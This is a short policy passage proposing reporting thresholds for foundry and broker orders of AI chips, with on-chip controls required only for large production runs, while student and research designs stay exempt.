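For rules aimed at large-scale AI, the best compromise is probably to exempt orders below a computing threshold and require brokers to report larger ones, including repeat orders that together exceed the threshold. An authority could then ask for an on-chip control only in chips that a customer planned to produce in large numbers for AI. Student designs and most research prototypes could continue as they do now, and the authority would look at a 28 nm production order before the foundry made the wafers.
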